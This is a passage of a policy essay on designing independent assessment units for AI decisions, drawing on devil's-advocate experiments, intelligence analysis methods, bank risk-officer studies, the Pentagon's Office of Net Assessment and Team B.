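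The director of an AI unit who wants a good case made for slow progress should hire someone who believes in it, rather than assign a colleague who expects AGI in two years to make it. An assigned devil's advocate can still be useful when everyone already agrees.

The experiments measured thoughts, ideas and searches for information more than whether the groups reached correct conclusions. Nemeth's scripts held the arguments constant, which made the comparison fair but excluded the main advantage Dewatripont and Tirole claim for advocates, which is that they find evidence nobody else would have looked for. The groups also met only briefly, whereas a chief executive who has worked with a dissenter for three years may have learned to take that person seriously or to ignore them.

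### Structured techniques

Intelligence agencies also try to guard against premature agreement by making analysts follow set procedures. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, marks where the evidence contradicts an explanation, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports one's existing view.

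The procedure is flawed because it ignores supporting evidence. An explanation with ten findings in its favour and two against loses to an explanation with none in its favour and one against. The procedure also gives no guidance on how to use prior probabilities.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method on 50 British analysts. They randomly assigned half to a half-day of training in the method and let the others work as they liked. All the analysts then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke. Under probability theory, the best answer was the Conda tribe, with a 46 percent chance.

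| What analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each item was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

*The rows have different totals because some untrained analysts' answers could not be classified on every point.*

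The training made the analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate, probably because it also led them to neglect the population shares. Dhami and colleagues conclude that the method may increase inconsistency and error. The participants averaged only 14 months in the job, so experienced staff might use it better, though they may also need it less. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that earlier experiments found little confirmation bias in British analysts to begin with.

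Mandel and Tetlock (2018) write in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted such techniques largely because respected insiders recommended them, and they suspect that some current practices make analysis worse. A charter that required an AI unit to use a particular technique would therefore risk making an untested habit permanent. Asking analysts to list all the evidence would keep the useful part of the table, and asking them to state how often similar events have happened before would repair its worst omission.

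### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI. The predictions that have failed so far must have been too early, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. More recently, experts seem to have expected too little, since the median date in a large survey that Sarma and colleagues also cite moved thirteen years earlier. The previous estimate may still have been reasonable, because good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But a government that had treated the previous median as a deadline would have had to redo its plans within a year. A unit should give its principal a range of dates and the observations that would change it.

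Many old forecasts cannot be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has studied long-range forecasting, found that they are often too imprecise to judge true or false. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if nobody still collects the relevant figures when it comes due. About a fifth of the Canadian analysts' numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, even though the analysts wrote for officials and in many cases looked less than a year ahead.

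Forecasts of benchmark scores stop being informative once models score near the maximum, as happened with MMLU. Forecasts of how much of a company's research its AI agents complete, or how much electricity its data centres use, should stay informative for longer. When the unit makes a forecast, it should also record who will judge the outcome and on what evidence.

Scores can also help with disputes such as the one between Naam and the forecasters he criticises. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools agree on questions in advance and say how much each possible answer would change their minds. Tetlock (2025) later co-wrote a paper on the limits of this approach in debates about AI risk. An assessment unit could ask each side for the probability that OpenAI's agents will complete more than 60 percent of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks by October 2027, up from 35 percent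 in October 2026. It could also ask what each side would conclude about 2030 from either result. A unit with access to the company's records could check the answer itself, while outsiders would need the company to publish the figure again.

A unit would need about fifty such questions, all independent, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups of forecasters as large as the nuclear specialists' advantage over the other respondents. A small staff could manage fifty questions that come due within a year, but results from questions that come due in 2035 would arrive too late to help a leader deciding now.

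Short-range scores may still help show which long-range forecasts to trust. In the 25-year study, accuracy declined more slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists had an advantage in the shorter forecasts, than on borders, where they had none. This comparison covers only two subjects, neither of which was changing as fast as AI, but it suggests that a unit should keep separate scores for each subject. A unit that forecasts computing power well may not be as good at forecasting what governments will do.

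## Statistical comparisons: does the reporting line change results?

Experiments with analysts and small groups cannot show whether a reporting line changes what a whole organisation does. For that, researchers need to compare many similar organisations, some with independent watchdogs and some without, on a common measure of performance. Banks come close to meeting these conditions because many employ a chief risk officer, an executive who watches for losses that could threaten the whole bank, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested all banks at once.

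A chief risk officer faces a difficulty similar to an assessment unit's, though the officer may also help set limits on lending and trading, and usually looks less far ahead. Traders and lending executives whose bonuses grow with the risks they take have a reason to play those risks down, much like a research director who wants to start the next training run.

### Thirteen banks

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how American banks were governed in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks but information on reporting lines for only 85, most of them large. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 banks form the comparison group. Twenty of them had a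 risk officer among their top executives, so some of these officers may have reported directly to the board or chief executive without the bank disclosing it.

The shares of the 85 banks lost 26 percent on average. The table gives the differences that remained after Aebi and colleagues adjusted for each bank's size, capital, loans and other characteristics.

| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Difference in share return (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
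|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | +24 | +7 to +41 |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | −28 | −55 to 0 |
| Risk officer is a top executive | −4 | −17 to +9 |
| Board has a risk committee | −31 | −54 to −7 |
| Each meeting of that committee in the year | +5 | +1 to +9 |

*The intervals follow from the published coefficients and t-statistics.*

These differences are very large, but they rest on thirteen banks, and the figure for officers who reported to the chief executive is only just distinguishable from zero. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth will neglect the risk officer's concerns. That would explain why reporting to the chief executive didn't help, but not why the six banks with this arrangement did so much worse than banks whose risk officer reported to somebody less senior, or that had no risk officer. More likely, the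 six banks differed from the rest in some other way.

A risk committee was associated with better returns only if it met at least seven times a year, but the average committee met about four times. This fits the earlier worry about advisers who meet too rarely to follow a decision, though only about twenty of the banks had such a committee.

Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons they did worse. Aebi and colleagues think boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time. If so, a direct reporting line to the board is useful only when the board and management want different things, and it would not help at an AI company whose directors were as eager as its chief executive to release the next model.

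### The selection problem

The main threat to all such comparisons is that cautious organisations may be more likely to choose independent risk officers. Suppose that, in a crisis, 50 cautious banks lose 20 percent each and 50 bold banks lose 50 percent each, and that reporting lines have no effect on these losses. If the risk officer reports to the board at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones, the banks with this reporting line will lose 26 percent on average and the rest will lose 44 percent. A researcher who could not observe caution would wrongly attribute the 18-point difference to the reporting line.

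Selection can also work the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks has a greater need for a strong risk officer. If such banks hire the best officers, a simple comparison will understate how much good the officers do.

Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from before the crisis, so they can rule out that heavy losses led banks to change them. They also found a similar pattern among 75 banks after adjusting for how each had performed in the 1998 crisis, which should capture some long-standing differences in caution. But they acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that affects a bank's losses only through its reporting line. Without one, they could not separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of being the kind of bank that chooses it.

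### Stronger risk functions over sixteen years

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, went further towards solving this problem. They followed 72 large American banking companies from 1995 to 2010 and scored the strength of each one's risk function every year. Four of the score's six items covered the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered the board's risk committee: whether an independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The score did not include the reporting line, so the study is about the officer's standing and the board's attention.

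Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days, or about twelve days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with tail risk between 5.4 and 13.2 percent lower, depending on the method. That is the difference between shareholders losing 4.7 percent on a bad day and losing 4.1 to 4.4 percent. This effect is much smaller and much more believable than the one Aebi and colleagues found.

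The higher estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences in caution between banks but not changes in a bank's caution over time. After a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, and the officer will then seem to have caused the cut.

Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used an instrument. Risk functions became stronger across the industry after the 1998 crisis, so they used the average improvement at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict the later strength of a given bank's function. Stronger risk functions were still associated with lower tail risk. But banks of similar size often share regulators and lines of business, so whatever led a bank's peers to strengthen their controls may also have changed its own risks. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in caution cannot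 explain the whole result.

The same study also found that banks whose share prices fell most in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not improve them more than other banks did. This makes the selection problem look more serious, because the organisations with the most to learn from a watchdog may be the least likely to strengthen one, even after a disaster.

The results also depend on the details of the analysis. In the abstract of a 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk functions before the crisis held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at its centre. In the 2012 version, this difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks. They also tested whether the officer's standing or the quality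 of the board's oversight mattered more, but neither had a significant separate effect when they compared each bank with itself over time. Somebody designing an AI unit could not use these results to decide whether a well-paid director or an attentive board matters more.

The two studies differ on whether a strong risk function reduces profits. Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce them in good years, because the bank will turn down risks that its rivals accept. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions earned more on their assets over the whole period, and that their share returns were no different outside the crisis. An AI company in a close race might still lose more through caution than a bank does, since a delay of a few months could end its lead.

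Pay is another measure of standing. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay. Elsewhere, Ellul and Yerramilli describe the measure as capturing the power of the chief financial officer, so it may not isolate risk managers. Lenders that pay their risk managers well may also choose borrowers more carefully for other reasons. The paper's main result is discouraging for outside supervision, because the more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans.

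### When the law required a risk officer

A better test would look at organisations that appointed a watchdog only because they had to. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

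*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks. It first compared changes in risk at banks that the new law forced to act with changes at banks that already met its requirements. Both groups faced the law's other provisions, so the effects of those provisions should largely cancel out. It then compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike except that the law required only the larger ones to have a committee. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to test the effect of risk officers in the same way.

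The study found no sign that the mandates made banks safer. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary of the study's later version on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 statistical tests on data up to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the tests, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the other 83 percent. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, though usually fewer than 14 percent showing higher risk. But the tests reuse the same banks, so this is weak evidence of harm.

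Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, so a study that looked only at banks that had appointed a risk officer would have shown them becoming safer and led to the opposite conclusion. Banks' average annual filing also used the word "risk" more often, rising from 170 times in 2005 to 322 in 2015. Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, notes that this increase had nothing to do with the requirement to have a committee or an officer.

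The study by Balasubramanyan and colleagues has three limits. They could not tell from public documents whether risk officers really reported to the people the law named, so they tested only whether the post existed. There was also no banking crisis after 2010 like the one in 2008, when Ellul and Yerramilli found the clearest benefits. Finally, the two studies define the post differently. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit or compliance officer with company-wide responsibility as a risk officer, and by that definition every bank had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title, so some of the banks that the law forced to act may only have renamed an existing job.

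They also describe two earlier studies with discouraging results. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that risk committees formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to use more derivatives, contracts that can be used to insure against losses or to gamble. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to moral licensing, people's tendency to feel free to act less responsibly after doing something responsible. An AI company leader who had set up an assessment unit might likewise feel safer approving a risky training run, even if the unit had said nothing reassuring about it.

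Two explanations could reconcile the Dodd-Frank results with those of Ellul and Yerramilli. One is that strong risk functions never reduced risk much, and cautious banks tended to have them. The other is that a risk officer helps a bank only if its leaders want to listen, and not if they appointed the officer to satisfy a regulator. The difference matters for AI because, if the second explanation is right, a prime minister who wants unwelcome advice should set up a unit, but a law forcing every AI laboratory to have one would achieve little by itself. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by following banks that kept the same risk officer when a new chief executive arrived.

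### Few laboratories and rare disasters

Comparisons like these would hardly work for AI units. Suppose that a frontier AI laboratory has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure over five years, and that a good assessment unit would halve it. If five laboratories had such a unit and five did not, there would be a 46 percent chance that none of the ten failed, leaving no difference to measure. A study would need about 870 laboratories to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. This also assumes that failures are independent, but laboratories copy one another's methods, and one accident would change how all of them behave. If a law applied only above a certain level of computing power, comparing companies just above and just below that level would not help much either, because even fewer companies would be near it than there were banks near $50 billion.

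Because bank failures are rare, Ellul and Yerramilli studied bad trading days, which happen every year. An AI laboratory could similarly count the times its models acted outside their permissions, or the times a team's forecast to the chief executive proved too optimistic. Incident counts can mislead, because a laboratory with a more watchful unit will find more incidents and may seem more dangerous than one that doesn't check for them.

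Forecasts are easier to use, and a single organisation could run an experiment with them. Research teams ask for computing power many times a year and say what they expect to achieve with it. A chief executive could randomly choose which requests the assessment unit will check, tell the teams beforehand, and later compare the accuracy of the checked and unchecked forecasts. Random selection would avoid the problem in the bank studies, because caution could not influence which requests the unit checked. The experiment would show whether a unit makes routine reports more honest, but teams might behave differently when the decision is whether to halt their most important project.

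## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 1973 to 2026

People who want new assessment units cite the Office of Net Assessment more often than any other office. It ran for 51 years under two permanent directors, until a Secretary of Defense closed it by memorandum in March 2025. Seven months later the Pentagon brought it back in a smaller form. Researchers can study this long history, but they cannot compare the office with hundreds of similar ones, as they did with banks.

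### Andrew Marshall's office

According to CNAS, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agreed in 1973 to set up the office to give the Secretary of Defense an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, was an economist by training who had worked with Schlesinger at RAND. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) lists him as director from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, just over 41 years. He served under eight presidents and retired at 93. Marshall told his staff that they were there "to inform, not to please" and should be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom.

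A director who has outlasted several Secretaries has little reason to flatter the next one. But Marshall's long tenure makes the office harder to learn from, because nobody can tell how much of its reputation came from its design rather than from him. The only comparison is the decade under his successor, James Baker, a retired Air Force officer who took over in May 2015 and led the office until it closed.

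The direct reporting line gave Marshall access to every Secretary, but some paid him much more attention than others, which fits Betts's view that the reader matters as much as the warning. The office's influence often depended on the Secretary's priorities and personal relationship with the director, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s to develop ways of fighting that used speed, precise weapons and better surveillance.

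The office commissioned much of its research from outside contractors. It had a dozen staff and a research budget of about $20 million a year, or roughly $1.7 million of research for each person to commission and check. Using contractors let such a small office study almost anything and drop a subject without dismissing anyone. It also let Marshall fund research long before anyone else wanted it. He supported Michael Pillsbury's research on China from the early 1970s, about twenty years before the office began warning about Chinese military power.

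A contractor who depends on one office for work has the same reason to agree with its director as Prendergast's employee has to agree with a supervisor. Marshall's scepticism may have limited this problem, but a charter cannot guarantee that the next director will be as sceptical. A new unit could reduce the risk by sometimes giving two contractors the same question without telling either about the other.

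### How a net assessment works

The office's founders asked it to describe the current state of the competition, the trends, each side's comparative advantages and disadvantages, and likely sources of problems and opportunities. These four requests amount to a method. The following example uses invented figures to apply the method to one of the questions the office became known for, how heavily military spending burdened the Soviet economy.

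The first step is to measure the current state. A country's military burden is its military spending divided by its total output. Both were hard to measure for the Soviet Union, because the state set prices and kept most of its military budget secret. Suppose analysts first estimate a rival's military spending at $60 billion and its output at $1,000 billion, a burden of 6 percent. They then learn that its arms factories are so inefficient that the same weapons cost $90 billion to make, and that its output is only $600 billion. Their estimate of the burden rises to 15 percent.

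The rival has the same weapons as before and a smaller economy to support them, so the new figure does not mean that it is stronger. If the burden had risen because analysts had discovered more weapons, the Secretary would have had good reason to worry more. An assessment therefore has to report both the change in a number and the reason for it.

The second step is to project the trends. If military spending grows at rate m and output at rate g, the burden after T years is today's burden multiplied by ((1 + m)/(1 + g))^T. If spending grows 4 percent a year and output grows 2 percent, the rival's burden reaches 18 percent after ten years.

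| Invented figures for the rival | First estimate | Corrected estimate | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending ($ billion) | 60 | 90 | 133 |
| Total output ($ billion) | 1,000 | 600 | 731 |
| Military burden | 6% | 15% | 18% |

The third step is to look for differences between the two sides that one of them can use. Suppose that American output is $1,500 billion, and that a new bomber would cost America $10 billion a year and lead the rival to spend another $10 billion a year on air defence. The bomber would take 0.67 percent of American output, while the air defence would take 1.67 percent of the rival's, a share two and a half times as large.

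The last step is to judge whether this difference is an opportunity or a problem for the Secretary. The bomber puts a heavier burden on the rival only if the rival responds by spending more than $4 billion a year. If its generals ignore the bomber, or find a cheap way to shoot it down, the bomber will mainly add to America's own burden. The result depends on how the rival's leaders make decisions, which can't be determined from economic statistics. War games are one way to study those decisions, because players act as the rival's commanders and respond to each move. The office conducted thousands of them, often with the armed services or think tanks.

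An AI unit could apply the same four steps to computing power. It would estimate how much each country has, how fast it is growing, which country depends more on imported chips, and how a rival government would respond to tighter export controls. As with the bomber, the rival's response would be the hardest part to predict and could reverse the conclusion.

### Testing the claimed successes

Admirers credit the office with recognising that military spending was a crippling burden on the Soviet economy. The Soviet collapse in 1991 is consistent with that estimate, but it had many causes, and a state can also collapse under a moderate burden. To show that the estimate was useful, one would also have to identify a decision that an American leader made because of it. The Reagan administration had other reasons to build up its forces, so the build-up alone does not show that Marshall's estimates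 changed anything.

Another of the office's best-known works compared the opposing forces in Central Europe during the Cold War. No one can check that assessment against events, because the two sides never went to war. Much of net assessment has this problem, since analysts estimate who would win a war and leaders use the estimate to prevent that war. Mandel and Barnes left such conditional judgments out of their study of Canadian analysts for a similar reason.

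The office's work on information technology is easier to check. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, the office forecast that information technology would greatly speed up warfare and make new weapons more precise and more widely available. Both have happened. In 2003, American forces used speed and precision to defeat Iraq's regular army in weeks, but the invasion led to an insurgency that lasted for years. Critics complain that the office too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats. That is partly a complaint about the job it was given, since many other people in the Pentagon were working on those wars. Still, a Secretary who relied on Marshall's forecast to plan for the Iraq war would have prepared for the invasion but not the insurgency.

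The office's strongest claim to foresight is its assessment of China. In the 1990s, its analysts concluded that China intended to gain the power to overturn the American-led order, while most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community. China did become a serious military rival. The simple rule that large, fast-growing countries build large armed forces would have predicted much of this, so the office deserves credit mainly for its view of what Chinese leaders wanted, which remains harder to verify.

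The office may also have influenced what it was predicting, since some of the Chinese military modernisation that worried Marshall's staff may have drawn on his own ideas about technology and war. Chen Zhou, a Chinese general and the main author of four Chinese defence white papers, called Marshall a hero and said that the Chinese had translated every word Marshall wrote. Rival governments will also read what a unit publishes about how AI will change the balance of power, which is one of the better arguments for keeping some assessments secret.

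Critics also accuse the office of exaggerating threats. Its directive required the director to identify emerging threats and opportunities, and a director who kept reporting that there were none would have had trouble defending the budget. The office also championed a plan of its own, Air-Sea Battle, for a war with China that would begin with American bombers and submarines destroying long-range radar, followed by a larger naval assault. People who champion a plan for fighting one country have a stake in seeing that country as the main danger. If the office had been strictly an assessment unit, the armed services would have developed the plan and the office would have assessed it.

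China's rise weakens the accusation in that case, but other work is harder to defend. In 2003 Marshall commissioned a report from Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall that described a sudden change in the climate. By 2020, Britain would have Siberian weather, rising seas would have flooded major European cities, and shortages of water and energy would have led to war. None of this had happened by then. The report has "scenario" in its title, so its defenders can say it was never a forecast, but then it should not count as a success if something similar happens later. An assessment unit should say in advance which of its products it is willing to have scored for accuracy.

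The office produced a very large number of studies, and people remember the few that came true. Suppose it made 200 unconventional claims in 50 years, each with a one-in-twenty chance of being right. It would have had a better than 99 percent chance of being right at least three times, enough to earn a reputation for foresight. Such an office might still be worth having, but if only one warning in twenty proves right, preparing for every warning is worthwhile only when the disaster would cost more than twenty times as much as the preparation that prevents it. A Secretary needs to know the office's success rate to decide how seriously to take its next warning.

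Outsiders cannot calculate that rate because much of the work is secret. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that some of the office's products went to only one or two readers. The department could still calculate it. Reviewers with security clearances could draw a random sample of old assessments, list the claims definite enough to check, and have experts from outside the office judge them, much as Mandel and Barnes did in Canada. A new unit could make this easier by keeping such a list from its first year.

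Much of the public praise for the office comes from people with ties to it. Andrew Krepinevich once worked there and co-wrote Marshall's biography, and his admiring essay appears on the websites of two Washington think tanks, CNAS and the Hudson Institute. Other former staff went on to industry, universities and think tanks, and James Roche, who worked for Marshall in the 1970s, became Secretary of the Air Force. Former staff know the secret work better than anyone, so their opinion is useful, but it cannot replace a review by people who do not owe part of their careers to the office.

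### The office's work on AI

In its last decade the office studied how AI might affect national security, especially how institutions built for the Cold War would cope with it. According to Defense One, a 2016 summary study became the basis for a public report by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2017. The 2016 study identified a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI, a reference to the period more than 500 million years ago when many new kinds of animals appeared. It concluded that the new machines would make war cheaper and faster and reduce the advantage of "exquisite platforms" such as $90 million jets.

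If an attack drone costs $50,000, an attacker can buy 1,800 of them for the price of one such jet. The attacker then comes out ahead, at least financially, if more than one drone in 1,800 destroys a jet on the ground. The defender can improve the odds with shelters, jamming and cheap interceptors, but these also cost money, and the defender has to protect every airfield within range.

The war in Ukraine supports this part of the study. Ukraine, the poorer side, has used drones to destroy expensive Russian ships and air defences, as one would expect from the study's argument about cost. The war shows that the office was looking at the right question several years before it became obvious, but one war does not show that expensive weapons have lost their value everywhere, since a small drone cannot carry a heavy load across an ocean.

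The evidence on AI itself is weaker. A person can fly a cheap drone by remote control, so much of what drones have achieved in Ukraine may be due more to cheap electronics than to AI. The prediction that war would become faster is too vague to judge. Drones may have shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it, but the war has lasted more than four years. Reviewers could have scored a forecast of the time from detection to attack if it had included a date and a probability.

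The 2016 findings, as Defense One summarises them, concern machines on the battlefield. Ten years later, the most pressing questions also involve models that help write their successors and find weaknesses in software. Baker, who has since joined Anthropic, told Defense One that people spend too little time on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and that the greatest risk is to the survival of present institutions in war and peace. Almost everyone missed these questions in 2016, but the office's directive may have made the omission more likely. It told the director to compare American military capabilities with those of other countries, but the companies that train the most capable models are neither part of the armed forces nor foreign states. Chilukuri's complaint that the office saw technology only through its effects on the military seems fair here.

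Defense One does not connect the study to any Pentagon purchasing decision. It says that the office's earlier ideas about information technology prompted a "rethinking" of how the forces were organised, and that Congress has been slow to change Cold War institutions. Even if the study's early warning that cheap drones threaten expensive jets proves accurate, it had little practical value unless it persuaded the department to buy more drones, protect its airfields or order fewer jets.

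### From budget cuts to closure

The office survived several threats before 2025. In late 2013, when Marshall was 92, the Pentagon considered the office's future during a round of budget cuts and left it in place. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that Baker's appointment after Marshall retired reflected Secretary Ashton Carter's interest in near-term threats as well as the traditional studies, which looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Near-term work gives a Secretary a reason to read what the office writes, but it also makes the office easier to replace, because many other people in the Pentagon study near-term threats.

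Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, was the office's most persistent critic. In 2020 he introduced an amendment to cut its budget to $10 million a year. In a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth on 7 February 2025, he questioned whether the office was still necessary and accused it of wasting money. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on its contracts for the previous ten years.

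The letter cited some of the office's odder projects, including a 2009 workshop report called *On the Nature of Americans as a Warlike People* and a study that offered a medical diagnosis of Vladimir Putin. The workshop report can plausibly be defended, because net assessment compares both sides and Americans' willingness to fight is part of that comparison. The diagnosis is harder to justify because no one could confirm it without examining Putin, though an American leader would want to understand how he makes decisions.

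An office free to study what nobody has asked for will commission some work that looks foolish, and critics will quote the titles. A director can prepare for this by recording, before anyone knows the result, why each study seemed worth paying for. Grassley's request for a list of net assessments was useful despite its hostile tone. A reviewer would need a list of everything the office had produced to work out its success rate, and the list would also show whether contracts for peripheral subjects had crowded out the comparisons the office existed to make.

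Hegseth closed the office on 13 March 2025, 34 days after Grassley's letter. In a memorandum, he ordered the department to reassign the civilian staff, return the military staff to their services and cancel all the office's contracts. He also gave the Deputy Secretary 30 days to submit a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and that the department remained committed to forward-looking assessments.

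Cost alone does not convincingly explain the closure. Grassley claimed, according to The Independent, that closing the office would save more than $20 million a year, or about 0.0024 percent of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. The office paid for itself if its advice made the rest of the budget even that much more effective. This is a weak defense, however, because it would justify almost any small office, including a useless one that claimed to be influential. Wasteful contracts would have been a good reason to cancel those contracts and tighten supervision, but they do not explain why the department also dispersed the staff.

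Politics may have played a part. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points to a post on X from the day after the memorandum, in which a Pentagon account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Trump's supporters use this phrase for the investigations into links between his 2016 campaign and Russia. The post shows how the department wanted the public to see the closure, which may not be why it happened. But it suggests that at least some officials saw the office as an opponent, as often happens to a unit whose job is to tell leaders what they do not want to hear.

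Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, called the decision to abolish the office "shortsighted". Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who runs a defence think tank, said that the department was abolishing an office that had helped leaders through the Cold War just when the world had begun to resemble that period again. Breaking Defense expected the cancelled contracts to affect a number of Washington think tanks, so some of the office's defenders may have had a financial interest in its survival. They defended it quickly and publicly but did not save it. Because the office's most important work was secret, few readers outside the Pentagon could say from experience what the country would lose.

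### A smaller office

In October 2025 the Pentagon reinstated a smaller version of the office with a lower budget. The Washington Post reported on 24 October that Hegseth had restored and downgraded it. The official record is less clear about its return, because in August 2026 the Historical Office still listed both the office and the post of director among the department's abolished positions, and named nobody as Baker's successor.

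The record may be out of date, or the new office's head may be too junior for a list of key officials. The second explanation fits the word "downgraded". The old director was a principal staff assistant, a rank whose holders advise the Secretary and Deputy Secretary directly. In the same month, Hegseth took this rank away from the official responsible for privacy and civil liberties. If the new head of net assessment also lacks it, someone else in the department may be able to decide which findings reach the Secretary, and the office will have lost the protection against censorship that made it a model for others.

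The Historical Office's record also shows how easily a Secretary could abolish the Office of Net Assessment. Hegseth did so by administrative action, without a vote in Congress. Other Pentagon posts created by administrative action have appeared and disappeared as Secretaries changed. The post of Assistant Secretary for International Security Policy existed in three separate periods between 1981 and 2006. Another assistant secretary post, for policy and plans, lasted eight months and ended when its only holder left. By that standard the Office of Net Assessment was durable, lasting ten years after its founder left.

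A law would have forced Hegseth to ask Congress before closing the office, but it would not have guaranteed that the office lasted longer. Congress created the post of Chief Management Officer in December 2016, made its holder the third-highest civilian in the department, and abolished the post in January 2021. The Office of Net Assessment, which had no such rank, lasted more than twelve times as long. These are only two cases, and they involved very different work, but they suggest that a legal basis protects a unit from one hostile leader, while lasting for decades also depends on offering something that successive leaders want to keep.

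Restoring the office could not undo all the damage, because the memorandum had scattered the staff and ended the contracts, and experts who have moved to other work may not come back. A seven-month gap may matter little for an office that studies military balances over 20 or 30 years, but it would matter far more for an AI unit. If METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of task that AI models can complete, doubles every four months, it would more than triple before the unit reopened.

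## Units created to contradict the prevailing view

Unlike the Office of Net Assessment, which was free to agree with the rest of the Pentagon, some units exist to challenge an official judgment. Governments have usually created them after a surprise or because someone powerful believed the official analysts were wrong.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders re-examine its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of advisers from outside government, believed that the intelligence agencies' joint estimates had understated Soviet progress. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused the board's request in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment. Three panels studied air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives (Cahn, 1993, *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*). The panel on objectives,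 led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

The organisers deliberately chose members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, according to the panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976). They asked the panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies believed. Able people can make a good case for many false conclusions, so a yes from the panel should barely have changed a president's mind. The members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little.

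Team B argued that official analysts relied on what satellites and other technical systems could count, and guessed at Soviet motives by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". Because Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union built missiles only to deter an attack. Team B pointed to Soviet military writings, civil defence and hardened command posts as signs that Soviet leaders intended to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

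The agencies' record partly supported this criticism. In a mid-1960s estimate, they wrote of long-range missiles, "We do not believe that the USSR aims at matching the United States." By 1968 they expected the Soviet Union to have more land-based launchers than the United States soon.

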